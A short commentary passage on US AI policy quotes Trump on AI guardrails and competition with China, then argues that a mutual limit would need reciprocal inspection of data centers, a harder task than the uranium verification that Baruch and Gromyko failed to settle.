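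In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The condition about China leaves more room for agreement than the second remark suggests. It concerns the gap between the two countries, so a limit that slowed both equally would satisfy it. Washington would then need a way to inspect Chinese data centers, and would have to let China inspect American ones. Baruch and Gromyko failed to solve a similar problem with uranium mines and a few large factories, which are much easier to inspect than software.
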